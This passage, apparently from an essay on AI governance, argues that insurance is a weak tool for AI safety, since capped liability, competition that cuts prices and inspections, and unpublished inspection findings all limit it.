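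Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to estimate and small enough for the insurer to pay. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, however many people an accident harms, so it has too little reason to worry about the worst cases. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that had gone years without a claim might cut prices and inspections. An insurer would also have little reason to publish what its inspectors found, so the public might learn that a developer had coverage without learning why the insurer thought the model was safe.
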